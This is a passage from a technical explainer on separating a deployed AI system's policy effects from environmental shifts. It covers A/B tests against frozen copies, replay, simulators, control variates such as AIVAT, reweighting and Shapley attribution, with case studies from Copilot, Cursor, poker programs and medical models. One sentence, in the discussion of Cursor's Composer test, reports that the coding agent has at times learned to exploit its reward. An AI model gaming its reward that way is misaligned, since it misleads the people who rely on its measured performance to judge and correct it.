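These figures hold only if the version alone affects success on each kind of ticket. If the clearer help page mentioned earlier had caused the whole improvement, the old version would also have scored 68% in month 2. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to run both versions in the same conditions.

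### A frozen copy on live traffic

A *frozen copy* is an unchanged earlier version of the system that the operator keeps running as a reference. In month 2, the operator sends a random share of tickets to the frozen copy and the rest to the new version. The difference between the two groups' scores estimates the policy effect in the new environment. The change in the frozen copy's score since month 1 estimates the environment's effect on the old policy, provided the grader has stayed the same. The operator cannot use live traffic to measure how the new version would have done in month 1.

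Software companies call this random split an A/B test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such tests at Microsoft, where teams wanted to replace several models that suggest code edits with a single one. For each test, they drew a small random sample of eligible users and divided it equally between the candidate and the production system. Most tests ran for at least seven days to include both weekdays and weekends. The teams also checked that each group had received its intended share of users, since a mismatch can mean that the assignment or the logging is faulty.

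Random assignment does not correct for multiple statistical tests or separate the effects of changes released together. The final Copilot candidate reduced the number of suggestions users dismissed by 10.06%, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The candidate also came with new client software, the part of the product that decides when and how to show a suggestion. In a separate test with the model held fixed, a client setting that stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22.40%. A test that changes both the model and the client therefore measures their combined effect.

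Detecting a small effect by comparison with a frozen copy takes a lot of traffic. With success rates of 65% and 68%, each group needs about 2,000 independent tickets before the 3-point gap reaches two standard errors. An operator with 500 tickets a month would need about eight months to collect the 4,000 tickets for both groups, and customers in the frozen group would get the worse version throughout.

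*Spillover* between the groups can distort the comparison. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) explains that most experiments on Khanmigo, an AI tutor, assign a version to each conversation rather than to each user, which yields more data points. A pupil may therefore get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. If A taught the pupil fractions well, the pupil also does better with B, and the measured difference shrinks. Developers can avoid this by giving each user only one version, as in the e-commerce search test in *PageLLM* (2025). But this does not prevent spillover when users share a resource. If two versions of Lyft's matching program draw on the same pool of drivers, each version changes which drivers are available to the other.

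Users also adapt. Someone who has spent months with the old version knows which phrasings work, so a new version may look worse in its first week than it will later. It may also look better at first if people try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest. Longer tests reduce both problems. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports a four-day test by the search team at Roblox, a games platform, with 10% of users in each group. The number of games that users went on to play from a search rose by 0.34%, which was statistically significant. The comparison was fair because both groups were tested over the same days, but the test was too short to show whether the gain lasts or holds on the other days of the week.

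A frozen copy becomes outdated when its environment changes. If the company rewrites its refund rules, the frozen copy keeps quoting the old ones and fails. The new version's lead then grows, even if its only advantage is having been trained on the new rules. That lead is a real policy effect in the new environment, but it is weak evidence that training has made the agent better in general. Replacing the frozen copy with a more recent version fixes this but leaves the operator with a series of short comparisons against different references. Microsoft's teams tested their model in two phases against two different controls and declined to multiply the results into one overall gain, because the controls, periods and users all differed. An operator who needs a long-run figure can run the old and new frozen copies side by side for a while before retiring the old one.

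### Cursor's test of Composer 1.5

Cursor, which makes the code-completion tool mentioned earlier, also trains a coding agent called Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor serves the current model to users, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from their interactions and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights and tests the new version for significant regressions. If the model passes, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Data from older versions would make an already noisy signal harder to use.

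A long-lived frozen copy is more valuable when releases are this frequent. If each release lost 0.1 points, too little for the tests to detect, a month of releases at five-hour intervals would lose about 14 points. Comparing each release only with its predecessor could miss this loss, but comparing it with a copy frozen at the start of the month would reveal it.

Cursor tested Composer 1.5 with an A/B test in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user, and reported three changes:

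| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

If Cursor assigned users at random and ran both versions over the same period, these differences cannot be explained by a holiday, an outage at a shared supplier, a run of harder projects or a new rule for recognising a dissatisfied message, because each would have affected both groups alike. In a before-and-after comparison, any of them could have produced the whole change.

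The size and reliability of the gains are hard to judge because Jackson and colleagues do not report how many users took part, how long the test ran, whether Cursor assigned versions by user or by conversation, how uncertain the figures are, or what the starting levels were. If the figures are relative changes and 80% of edits persisted before, a rise of 2.28% means 1.8 percentage points, and about 3,700 independent edits per group would be enough to put that rise two standard errors above zero. If only 40% persisted, the rise is 0.9 points and each group would need about 23,000 edits. Cursor has enough traffic for either, so chance is probably a smaller concern than the choice of measures. Persistent edits and dissatisfied messages resemble the user responses that Cursor turns into rewards, and Composer has at times learned to exploit its reward. An independent measure, such as how often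 developers later had to fix the agent's code, would be stronger evidence.

The same kind of test can measure the effect of one part of a system. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes an experiment that compared the agent with and without its semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning rather than by exact words. The experiment found that the tool mattered most for certain tasks, such as answering questions about large codebases.

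### Replaying recorded tasks

An operator who has saved tickets from both months can get all four scores by running both versions on both sets. Of the methods here, only this one runs the new version on month 1's actual tickets. Because each ticket goes to both versions, its difficulty affects both scores, which removes much of the noise in the difference between them.

Cursor builds its internal test set, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work. A tracing tool links finished code to the request that led to it, which provides a task and an accepted solution. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that each evaluation uses a fixed version of Cursor's server and client software. If the operator replays old tickets through today's tools, only the tickets come from the old environment.

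Replay fails when the new version does something the old one did not. Suppose the old agent answered a refund request straight away, while the new one first asks for the order number. The recording contains no reply to that question. The operator can stop there, invent a reply or ask a grader to guess how the conversation would have gone. Each choice can favour one version.

The Copilot tests faced this problem. Their replay software reconstructs a developer's workspace from a recording and prompts the candidate model for a suggestion. If the suggestion matches one that people have already scored, it gets that score. Otherwise a language model scores it, using the human scores as examples. Another test includes equal numbers of cases in which developers accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. A language model judges the new suggestion in light of what happened in the original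 case, although any recorded reaction was to a different suggestion.

Live tests can therefore catch faults that replay misses. Jain's example is output that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer using it. But live tests can miss faults too. During the first phase of the Copilot project, people trying the model noticed that it sometimes inserted code in the wrong place, which neither the replayed tests nor the A/B tests had caught. The teams then added a small set of test cases based on known failures, which every later candidate had to pass.

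Recorded tasks also become outdated. Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, and the tasks roughly doubled in size between its first version and its third. When Cursor introduced harder problems in May 2026, it warned people to compare scores only within the same version of the test. If an operator always uses the latest set, a change in score may again come from the tasks rather than the system, which replay was supposed to prevent. It is better to keep the old sets and run each new version of the system on both old and new tasks, as in the four-way table.

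### Simulators

A simulator can respond to actions that nobody has recorded. Cursor trains Composer 2 in simulated coding sessions, using a separate copy of its production server so that the agent's tools behave much as they do for customers. The platform can also copy a whole coding environment mid-task, including the computer's memory. An operator could use such copies to start the old and new versions from the same state and let each continue from there.

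The comparison is only as accurate as the simulator's responses. Jackson and colleagues consider the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, and point out that models of users introduce errors of their own. An error that lowers both versions' scores equally cancels out of the policy effect, but many errors affect the two versions differently. If simulated customers always reply to a question, while many real ones give up, a version that asks many questions will look better in the simulator than it is. A version trained there may also have learned the simulator's quirks, which gives it an advantage over a version trained elsewhere.

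Some differences between a simulator and real use are deliberate. *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor sometimes makes tools stricter in training than in production, to encourage more precise tool calls. That may help training, but an operator should undo such changes before using the simulator to estimate how a version would perform for customers.

### Subtracting known luck

The example needs 2,000 tickets per group mainly because chance makes each score noisy, but the operator can observe some of that chance variation. For example, the frozen copy might receive a larger share of hard tickets than the overall share among incoming tickets. If the operator knows the overall share, they can correct for the difference without changing what the test measures on average. Statisticians call the quantity used for this correction a *control variate*.

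Let Y be the outcome and W a quantity that is correlated with it and has a known average ω. The corrected outcome is

Ŷ = Y − c(W − ω)

for some constant c. Since W − ω is zero on average, Ŷ has the same average as Y whatever c is. Its variance is

Var(Ŷ) = Var(Y) + c² Var(W) − 2c Cov(Y, W).

To find the c that makes this smallest, we set its derivative, 2c Var(W) − 2 Cov(Y, W), to zero. This gives c = Cov(Y, W) / Var(W). Putting that value back into the formula leaves

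Var(Ŷ) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between Y and W. A control variate with a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and one with a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

In the ticket example, let W be 1 for a hard ticket and 0 for an easy one, with half of all tickets hard. The old version does 50 points worse on hard tickets, so c = −0.5. If 55% of the frozen copy's tickets happen to be hard, its expected raw score is 62.5%. The correction adds 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 points, and restores the expected 65%. Correcting both groups reduces the variance by about 27%, so the operator needs about 1,450 tickets per group instead of 2,000.

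The system version must not be able to influence W, the variable the operator corrects for. Conversation length, for example, correlates with success, but a better agent may also finish sooner, and correcting for length would then subtract part of the improvement that the test is supposed to measure. The label "hard" is safe to correct for only if someone assigns it before the agent answers and by the same rule for both groups.

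### AIVAT and luck in poker

In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the cards add so much noise that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Dealing the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped reduces the effect of luck, because each side gets the good hand once. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that this does not work directly with people, because they would remember the cards. Organisers instead have two people in separate rooms play the program from opposite sides of the same deal, but this helps only modestly.

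Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, use control variates instead. The method needs a *value function* u, a rough estimate of how much a player can expect to win after each possible event. After a card o has appeared, AIVAT adds the correction

(average of u over all the cards that could have appeared) − u(o).

Suppose a good card and a bad card are equally likely, and u assigns them values of +6 and −2 chips. The average is +2, so AIVAT subtracts 4 chips from the result after the good card and adds 4 after the bad one. These corrections average zero. They would still do so if u wrongly valued the good card at +20, because AIVAT would then subtract 11 chips after the good card and add 11 after the bad one. A poor value function can add noise, but it cannot favour either player on average. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, and Burch and colleagues point out that a player cannot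 raise it by adapting their play to the method.

An earlier method, MIVAT, made such corrections only for the cards. AIVAT also corrects for the agent's own random choices. Good poker players bluff unpredictably, so an agent may bluff with a certain probability, and whether it bluffs in a given hand is partly luck. If the evaluators know the agent's probabilities, they can correct for its choice as they do for a card. The opponent cannot see the agent's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT averages the result over all the private cards the agent could have held, weighted by how likely the agent was to reach that point with them. AIVAT does not correct for the opponent's choices if the opponent's probabilities are unknown.

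Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands that a poker program played against itself. The last column is calculated from the squared ratio of the standard deviations.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.962 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.293 | 67% |
| MIVAT, averaged over private cards | 16.073 | 38% |
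| AIVAT | 8.095 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to less than a third, so it needed only a tenth of the hands. The gain depends on how well the value function fits the players. In a much smaller poker game, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by over 99% when the value function came from the same strategy that both players used, but by only 48% to 75% when one player instead called or raised at random.

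AIVAT has also worked in games against people. DeepStack, a poker program that Schmid helped to develop, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Its raw winnings averaged 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. Using AIVAT barely changed the estimate, to 486 ± 40, but reduced the uncertainty by more than 80%.

### Choosing the correction after seeing the results

AIVAT is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the value function is fixed before the evaluation. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows what can happen when the value function is fitted to the evaluation data instead. Kim and Sandholm used 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. They could correct only for the cards because they didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities. They then adjusted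 the value function to make the corrected results on those same hands as consistent as possible.

All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. Poker players regard 0.1 as an immense win rate, and the players cannot all win because one player's gain is another's loss. The standard errors were mostly below 0.07, so these impossible results looked very precise. In a second experiment, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the value function to support a chosen conclusion. They could show, with overwhelming statistical significance, either that every player had won or that every player had lost.

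This does not contradict the proof. The corrections average zero because the value function assigns its values without knowing which cards will appear. Someone who tunes it to the cards that did appear can push the corrections in whichever direction they like. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that made this mistake, but the choice of value function can matter a great deal even without it. Pluribus's raw result was a loss of 70, with a standard error of 88. Its developers published an AIVAT estimate of a win of 48, with a standard error of 25, and used it to argue that the program was better than its opponents.

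Even a value function fixed in advance can increase the standard error. Kim and Sandholm trained one on 1,000 hands at a time and applied it to hands outside the training data. The standard error rose from 88 without the correction to 99 with it. They then gave less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain, which lowered the standard error to 75. At that level, the weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands than the raw results for the same precision. The 43% saving they report is relative to their own unweighted version. The weighting can also introduce bias, which they estimated at 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

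The operator of the support agent could make the same mistake with far simpler tools, by deciding which tickets were "hard" after seeing which ones the agent failed. That would let the operator explain away almost any drop. The operator should set the labels and the formula before looking at the results, and test them on earlier months. Even then, the operator can subtract less of the effect of chance than is possible in poker. The operator knows the probabilities of the random assignment and often those of the agent's choices, but nobody knows the probability that a particular customer will lose patience.

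## Dividing a past drop between causes from logged data

Operators often investigate a drop only after it has happened, when nobody has kept the old version running. The operator of the support agent then has two sets of logs, one from the old version in month 1 and one from the new version in month 2. Each entry records whether the ticket was easy or hard and whether the agent solved it. The operator can use these logs to estimate how much of the 12-point drop came from the new mix of tickets, but not to tell whether the new version is better than the old one.

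### Reweighting the old tickets

*Reweighting* estimates what month 1's score would have been with month 2's mix of tickets. The operator gives each month 1 ticket a weight, which is its kind's share in month 2 divided by its share in month 1. Easy tickets went from 80% to 50% of the total, so each counts as 50/80 = 0.625 of a ticket. Hard tickets went from 20% to 50%, so each counts as 50/20 = 2.5 tickets. The reweighted score is

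0.8 × 0.625 × 90 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 40 = 45 + 20 = 65%.

The change in mix therefore accounts for 65 − 80 = −15 points. The actual score was 68%, so changes in success within each kind of ticket account for the other +3 points. A large loss from the mix is a reason to train the agent on more hard tickets, not to bring back the old version.

The −15 is much more reliable than the +3. With 500 independent tickets a month, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the −15 and 3.1 points for the +3, so the +3 could easily be luck. Month 1 had only 100 hard tickets, and after reweighting they make up half of the score. The operator would need about 2,200 tickets a month for the +3 to be two standard errors above zero. The problem is worse for rarer kinds of ticket. If only 1% of month 1's tickets had been hard, five tickets would make up half of the reweighted score.

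### Two explanations for the same logs

Even with unlimited tickets, the +3 would combine two effects. The new version may handle tickets better or worse than the old one, and the tickets within each kind may have become easier or harder. Let F be the score that a frozen copy of the old version would have had in month 2. Then

3 = (68 − F) + (F − 65).

The first bracket is the effect of the new policy, and the second is the effect of changes in the tickets within each kind. F cancels, so the logs fit any value of F equally well. Here are two of them:

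| | Tickets of each kind unchanged | Tickets of each kind easier |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy on month 2's easy tickets (not in the logs) | 90% | 95% |
| Frozen copy on month 2's hard tickets (not in the logs) | 40% | 45% |
| Frozen copy on all of month 2's tickets (not in the logs) | 65% | 70% |
| New version on all of month 2's tickets | 68% | 68% |
| Effect of changes within each kind | 0 | +5 |
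| Effect of the new policy | +3 | −2 |

If the frozen copy would have scored 65%, the operator should keep the new version. If it would have scored 70%, perhaps because a clearer help page made every kind of ticket easier, the operator should restore the old version. Sorting the tickets into narrower kinds helps only if the new labels capture whatever made the tickets easier.

A more detailed log can narrow the question. Suppose it records whether the agent asked a clarifying question before answering a hard ticket. In month 1, the old version asked on 20% of hard tickets and solved 60% of those and 35% of the rest, so it solved 40% overall. If the new version asks on 36% of hard tickets and both success rates stay the same, the total rises to 44% because of the policy. If the new version still asks on 20% but both success rates rise by 4 points, the total is also 44%, but because the same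 actions work better than before.

The second pattern suggests a change in the environment, but it could also come from the new version asking better questions, since good and bad questions would have the same label in the log. The new version may also choose different tickets to ask about. Recorded actions therefore help separate the causes only when actions with the same label are the same in practice and are taken on comparable tickets.

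Release dates can help too. If the operator released the new version on the 1st of the month and the help page on the 15th, the first two weeks show the new version without the help page. Comparing only those two weeks with month 1 is fairer, provided nothing else changed on the 1st.

### Comparing only the cases that both periods share

Reweighting fails altogether when a kind of case is new. Suppose the company launches a product in month 2, and 10% of that month's tickets are about it. Their weight would be 10/0, because month 1 had no such tickets. An analyst can compare outcomes only for kinds of case that occur in both periods, which statisticians call the *overlap* requirement.

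Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by comparing outcomes on a *shared distribution*, an artificial mix made of cases that are reasonably common in both periods. If a kind of case x has share p(x) in the old period and q(x) in the new one, its share s(x) in the shared distribution is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is zero for a kind that is missing from either period, and small for one that is rare in either.

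To find the weights, the analyst trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a ticket came from each month. In an equal mixture of tickets from both months, an easy ticket has a probability of 0.5/1.3, or 38%, of coming from month 2, and a hard one has a probability of 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The analyst weights month 1's tickets by these probabilities, and month 2's tickets by the probability that they came from month 1. After weighting, both months have 68% easy tickets and 32% hard ones. The weights never exceed 1, so a few tickets are less able to dominate the result than in ordinary reweighting.

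The analyst now has four scores: 80% for month 1 as it was, 74.15% for month 1 with the shared mix, 76.78% for month 2 with the shared mix, and 68% for month 2 as it was. The changes from each score to the next add up to the whole 12-point drop. A second example is Cai and colleagues' employment model, which was trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. The last column lists the remedies they suggest.

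| Step | Ticket score, in points | Employment accuracy, in points | Remedy if the loss is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, with old outcomes | −5.85 | −0.78 | Reweight the old training data towards the new mix |
| Old outcomes to new outcomes, on the shared mix | +2.63 | −6.29 | Add a missing variable, or collect new labelled data |
| Shared mix to new mix, with new outcomes | −8.78 | −1.35 | Collect data on cases that used to be rare or absent |

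The employment model's accuracy fell from about 70% to 61%. Three quarters of the loss came from changed outcomes, with a standard error of about 1 point. Cai and colleagues knew the reason, because they had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, so people who looked alike to the model had different chances of employment in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

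A hidden variable can therefore make an input-mix shift look like a conditional shift. For example, the support agent's hard tickets might come from more experienced customers in month 2. If the log does not record customers' experience, it looks as if tickets of the same kind now turn out differently.

In another test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population. Changed outcomes accounted for almost none of the drop, and 17.21 points came from people who had been rare or absent in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. They then trained a model on data that included all ages but had too many young people. Reweighting that data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the largest loss, 5.15 points, again came from the step for which the suggested remedy is collecting more data. The table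 is therefore a guide to what to try, and reweighting may be worth trying before collecting more data. Cai and colleagues warn that how the loss is divided between the two steps for a changed mix of people can be somewhat arbitrary.

The result also depends on how the analyst describes each case. Cai and colleagues studied two models that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 or later. With ordinary training, changes in the mix accounted for 7.44 points of the drop and changed outcomes for none. A method called DANN trains the model to represent old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart. With DANN, changes in the mix accounted for only 1.74 points, but changed outcomes accounted for 5.29, and the model did no better on the new images. Images that the model represented similarly could still have different land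 uses in the two periods. An operator who sorts tickets by features that the agent has learned could run into the same problem.

The decomposition also assumes that the same model ran in both periods. The support agent's policy changed between months, so the +2.63 includes the same unknown policy effect as the +3 from simple reweighting. The method works only for scores that average over individual cases, and it fails if the periods have no cases in common.

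Two later methods change what the analyst compares. *TRACE* (2026) tests an old and a new model on the same old data, so a new mix of incoming cases cannot affect the comparison. It then relates the change in error to overfitting, to how much the model changed, and to how far the new training data differed from the old. Overfitting suggests stronger regularisation (a penalty on needless complexity), and a large change in the model suggests gentler fine-tuning. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with large losses that an average might hide, then searches for the variables behind each loss. The analyst must choose in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting, which makes it harder to look for a convenient excuse afterwards.

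### Switching one mechanism at a time

An operator may want to separate more than two kinds of cause. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) does this with a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which gives the probability of its values given the variables that point to it. In a hospital, for example, age might affect vital signs, and both might affect the risk of death.

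The calculation starts with every mechanism as it was in the old environment. The analyst switches one mechanism to its new form, records how much the score changes, then switches the next, until all are new. A mechanism's contribution can depend on which others have already changed, so the analyst repeats this in every possible order and averages each mechanism's contributions. This average is called the *Shapley value*, after a concept in game theory used to divide a jointly earned sum among players.

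The four-way comparison of policies and ticket mixes has two mechanisms, and so two orders:

| Order | Policy | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy first | +2.4 | −14.4 |
| Environment first | +3.0 | −15.0 |
| Average | +2.7 | −14.7 |

The two averages add up to −12, and the averaging splits the 0.6-point interaction equally between them. However, this method requires scores for all four cells of the comparison, and the logs contain only two.

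Most combinations of old and new mechanisms have no data. For example, nobody has observed patients with the ages of one region and the death risks of another. Zhang and colleagues estimate the scores by reweighting the old cases, multiplying together the weights for all the mechanisms they have switched. Every value that occurs in the new environment must therefore also occur in the old one. With n mechanisms there are 2ⁿ combinations (1,024 for ten), so larger graphs require approximations.

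Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some of the older patients, and tested it on 250 cases from the South. Its Brier score, an error measure for predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding more data on older Midwestern patients improved performance in the South by 10.8% and shrank the performance gap between the regions by 36.6%. Retraining on the Southern data, alone or merged with the old data, worked less well because there were so few Southern cases. The test confirms that the method can detect a known shift in age, but the true size of age's share was unknown.

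For each of five hospitals, they also trained a model to find tumour tissue in that hospital's images and tested it at the other four. Most of the losses in performance came from differences in the images, and few from differences in how the same image would be labelled. That result favours making the model robust to differences between hospitals' images over relabelling them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known causes and gave it the correct graph, it assigned the changes in accuracy to the right mechanisms.

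### When the graph is wrong

The causal graph matters because the same change in performance can have different causes. Suppose a model predicts Y as φX, where φ is a constant. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, X causes Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In another, Y causes X and the average of Y moves by the same amount. The model's squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, but the rise comes from a change in the distribution of X in the first and of Y in the second.

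*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do. If 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients have a fever in both hospitals, the probability that a feverish patient has sepsis is 47% in the first and 67% in the second.

An analyst who draws the arrow from fever to sepsis will find two changes, more fevers and a higher risk of sepsis for each feverish patient. If the arrow runs from sepsis to fever, only the frequency of sepsis has changed, so the model can be adjusted for that frequency without relearning how sepsis produces fever. When Zhang and colleagues gave their method a reversed arrow, it likewise divided the effect between two mechanisms, although only one had changed.

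Logs generally cannot show which variables cause which, so the analyst needs outside knowledge. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object that nobody can obtain complete knowledge of the causes in practice. Their method instead matches each new case to a similar old one using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of cases into the other with the least total change. The method can then estimate the model's performance from the old cases' correct answers and use Shapley values to find the features responsible for the change.

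Matching needs neither a causal graph nor labels for the new cases. It suits cases like a dirty camera lens, which changes the picture but not the object in it. But it assumes that the shift doesn't change the correct answers. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate performance without labels if any kind of shift is possible.

### When the records have changed

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much a wrong assumption can cost. They used data from a music-streaming service to predict which customers would cancel. In one scenario, customers really did listen less. In another, a failed link between two databases recorded half the customers as having no activity, although their listening had not changed. Leest and colleagues then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls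 with both missed cancellations and false alarms. The average errors of the estimates were:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database link failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting worked when the customers had changed. When the database link failed, reweighting gave extra weight to old customers who really were inactive and were more likely to cancel. Matching made the opposite mistake. When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed would have worked better than either method.

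Leest and colleagues combine the two kinds of correction. They use the data system's records, such as whether a database link succeeded, to reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes. They then reweight those cases using only variables that the fault did not affect. With missing data in the cancellation task, this cut the average error in F1 from 0.099 for plain reweighting to 0.068. In a loan-default task with missing data, however, the combined method had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.029 for assuming no change.

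The same approach estimates how much each repair would help. In a simulated twelve-week run, a failed link affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a faulty table of payment types would have helped most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp decline that coincided with a near doubling of cancellations. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults and, in their main experiments, specified for the method which ones were present. They have not yet tested it on faults in a live system.

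The rule for labelling tickets in a log can also change. Suppose an agent has a success rate of 90% on 80 easy tickets and 40% on 20 hard ones. A new rule then moves ten of the easy tickets, which the agent solves 76% of the time, into the hard group. Success rises to 92% on easy tickets and 52% on hard ones, although the tickets and answers are unchanged. Reweighting would show a 5-point loss from a harder mix and a combined 5-point gain from higher success on the two kinds, and both would be false. Relabelling both months by the same rule fixes this.

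### Text and agents

Overlap is harder to achieve with text than with two kinds of ticket, because hardly any two messages are the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models, using a similarity score called MAUVE, where values near 0 mean a large shift. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between prompts from different regions. A score that low suggests that reweighting one region's prompts to resemble another's would leave few usable cases, though MAUVE does not test overlap directly.

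Seegmiller and Preum also trained models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on another. A second language model compared their answers with those of models whose training data included the test setting. The models trained without that data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group differed. These percentages don't measure how much quality fell. The results support collecting training data from the new users, but they don't separate the loss caused by unfamiliar requests from the loss caused by similar requests that now needed different answers.

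Sorting messages into a few broad topics restores overlap, but it hides differences within each topic, as leaving out education did in the employment example. To check for such differences, the operator can mix tickets on the same topic from both months, remove the dates, and have people rate their difficulty. If they rate month 2's tickets as easier, the operator has reason to doubt that the new version caused the gain.

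For agents made of several parts, researchers have used Shapley values to estimate how much each part contributes to performance. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) swaps modules for tasks such as planning, reasoning and acting with alternatives, and measures the agent's performance under every combination. Modules with high Shapley values gave predictable gains when combined, which makes them good candidates for improvement. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the method to an agent's tools, using random sampling to avoid testing every combination. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies it to individual steps in a written procedure that an agent follows, and reuses earlier results because each new run is expensive.

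*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a recorded failure with different choices at selected steps. Two steps may cause a failure only together, so that changing either one prevents it. Testing them separately then assigns the whole failure to each, while the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over the possible orders of changing the steps, assigns half to each. The reruns also have to account for chance, because every random choice after the changed step is made again.

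All four methods need new runs of the agent, so logs alone are not enough. They divide performance among the agent's parts, whereas the operator of the support agent needs to separate the agent from its environment. If the operator has kept the old refund tool, they can include it in the swaps and measure how much the new approval step lowered performance. They cannot bring back month 1's customers, so they have to estimate the effect of the change in customers from the logs.

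## Deciding which environmental effects the system should answer for

Suppose the operator has established that harder tickets lowered the support agent's score by 15 points and that retraining raised it by 3. The operator still has to decide whether the next training reward should include the 15-point drop, which depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. Employers face a similar choice when they set a salesperson's bonus after a recession, and economists have studied it since the 1970s.

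### Comparing workers with their peers

An employer usually sees what a worker produced but not how hard the worker tried. The *informativeness principle*, which the economist Bengt Holmström and others developed, holds that the employer should measure performance as precisely as possible. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) explains that a more precise measure lets the employer get at least the same effort at a lower cost. In the usual version of the theory, this is because workers dislike risk, so they accept a bonus that depends partly on luck only if their average pay is higher.

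Colleagues' results can make the measure more precise. If everyone's sales fell this quarter, a drop in one salesperson's sales is weak evidence of low effort. *Relative performance evaluation* therefore pays a worker less for the same result when their peers did well, and more when their peers did badly.

For example, let a worker's output be

Y = e + S + ε,

where e is effort, S is a shock that affects everyone equally, and ε is the worker's own luck. S has a variance of 9 and ε a variance of 4, so luck gives Y a variance of 13. The employer also knows how far the peers' average is above or below normal. This figure is P = S + u, where the error u has a variance of 1. Four peers would give that precision if each had the same amount of individual luck as the worker. If the employer bases the bonus on Y − bP, the variance due to luck is

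9(1 − b)² + 4 + b².

Its derivative, −18(1 − b) + 2b, is zero at b = 0.9. The remaining variance is 0.09 + 4 + 0.81 = 4.9. The calculation is the same as for a control variate, with the peers' average as the known luck.

Suppose the worker normally produces 20 units but produces 15 in a month when the peers are 4 units below normal. The adjusted output is 15 + 0.9 × 4 = 18.6. The employer attributes 3.6 of the 5 missing units to conditions that month and the other 1.4 to the worker's effort and individual luck.

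The best weight is Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(u)), which is below 1 because the peers' average contains some luck of its own, u. If the shared shock, S, had a variance of only 0.5, subtracting the peers' average in full would raise the variance from 4.5 to 5. The best weight would be one third, which would lower the variance only to 4.33. For the support agent, the peer could be a frozen copy that handles a random share of the same month's tickets. If that share were very small, the frozen copy's score would be noisy, so the operator should subtract less of its change.

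A tournament is an extreme kind of relative evaluation, because it pays workers only by their rank. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) compares tournaments with individual contracts, which pay each worker only for their own output. In their model, the workers are identical and dislike risk, the employer is indifferent to it, and a shared shock adds the same amount to everyone's output.

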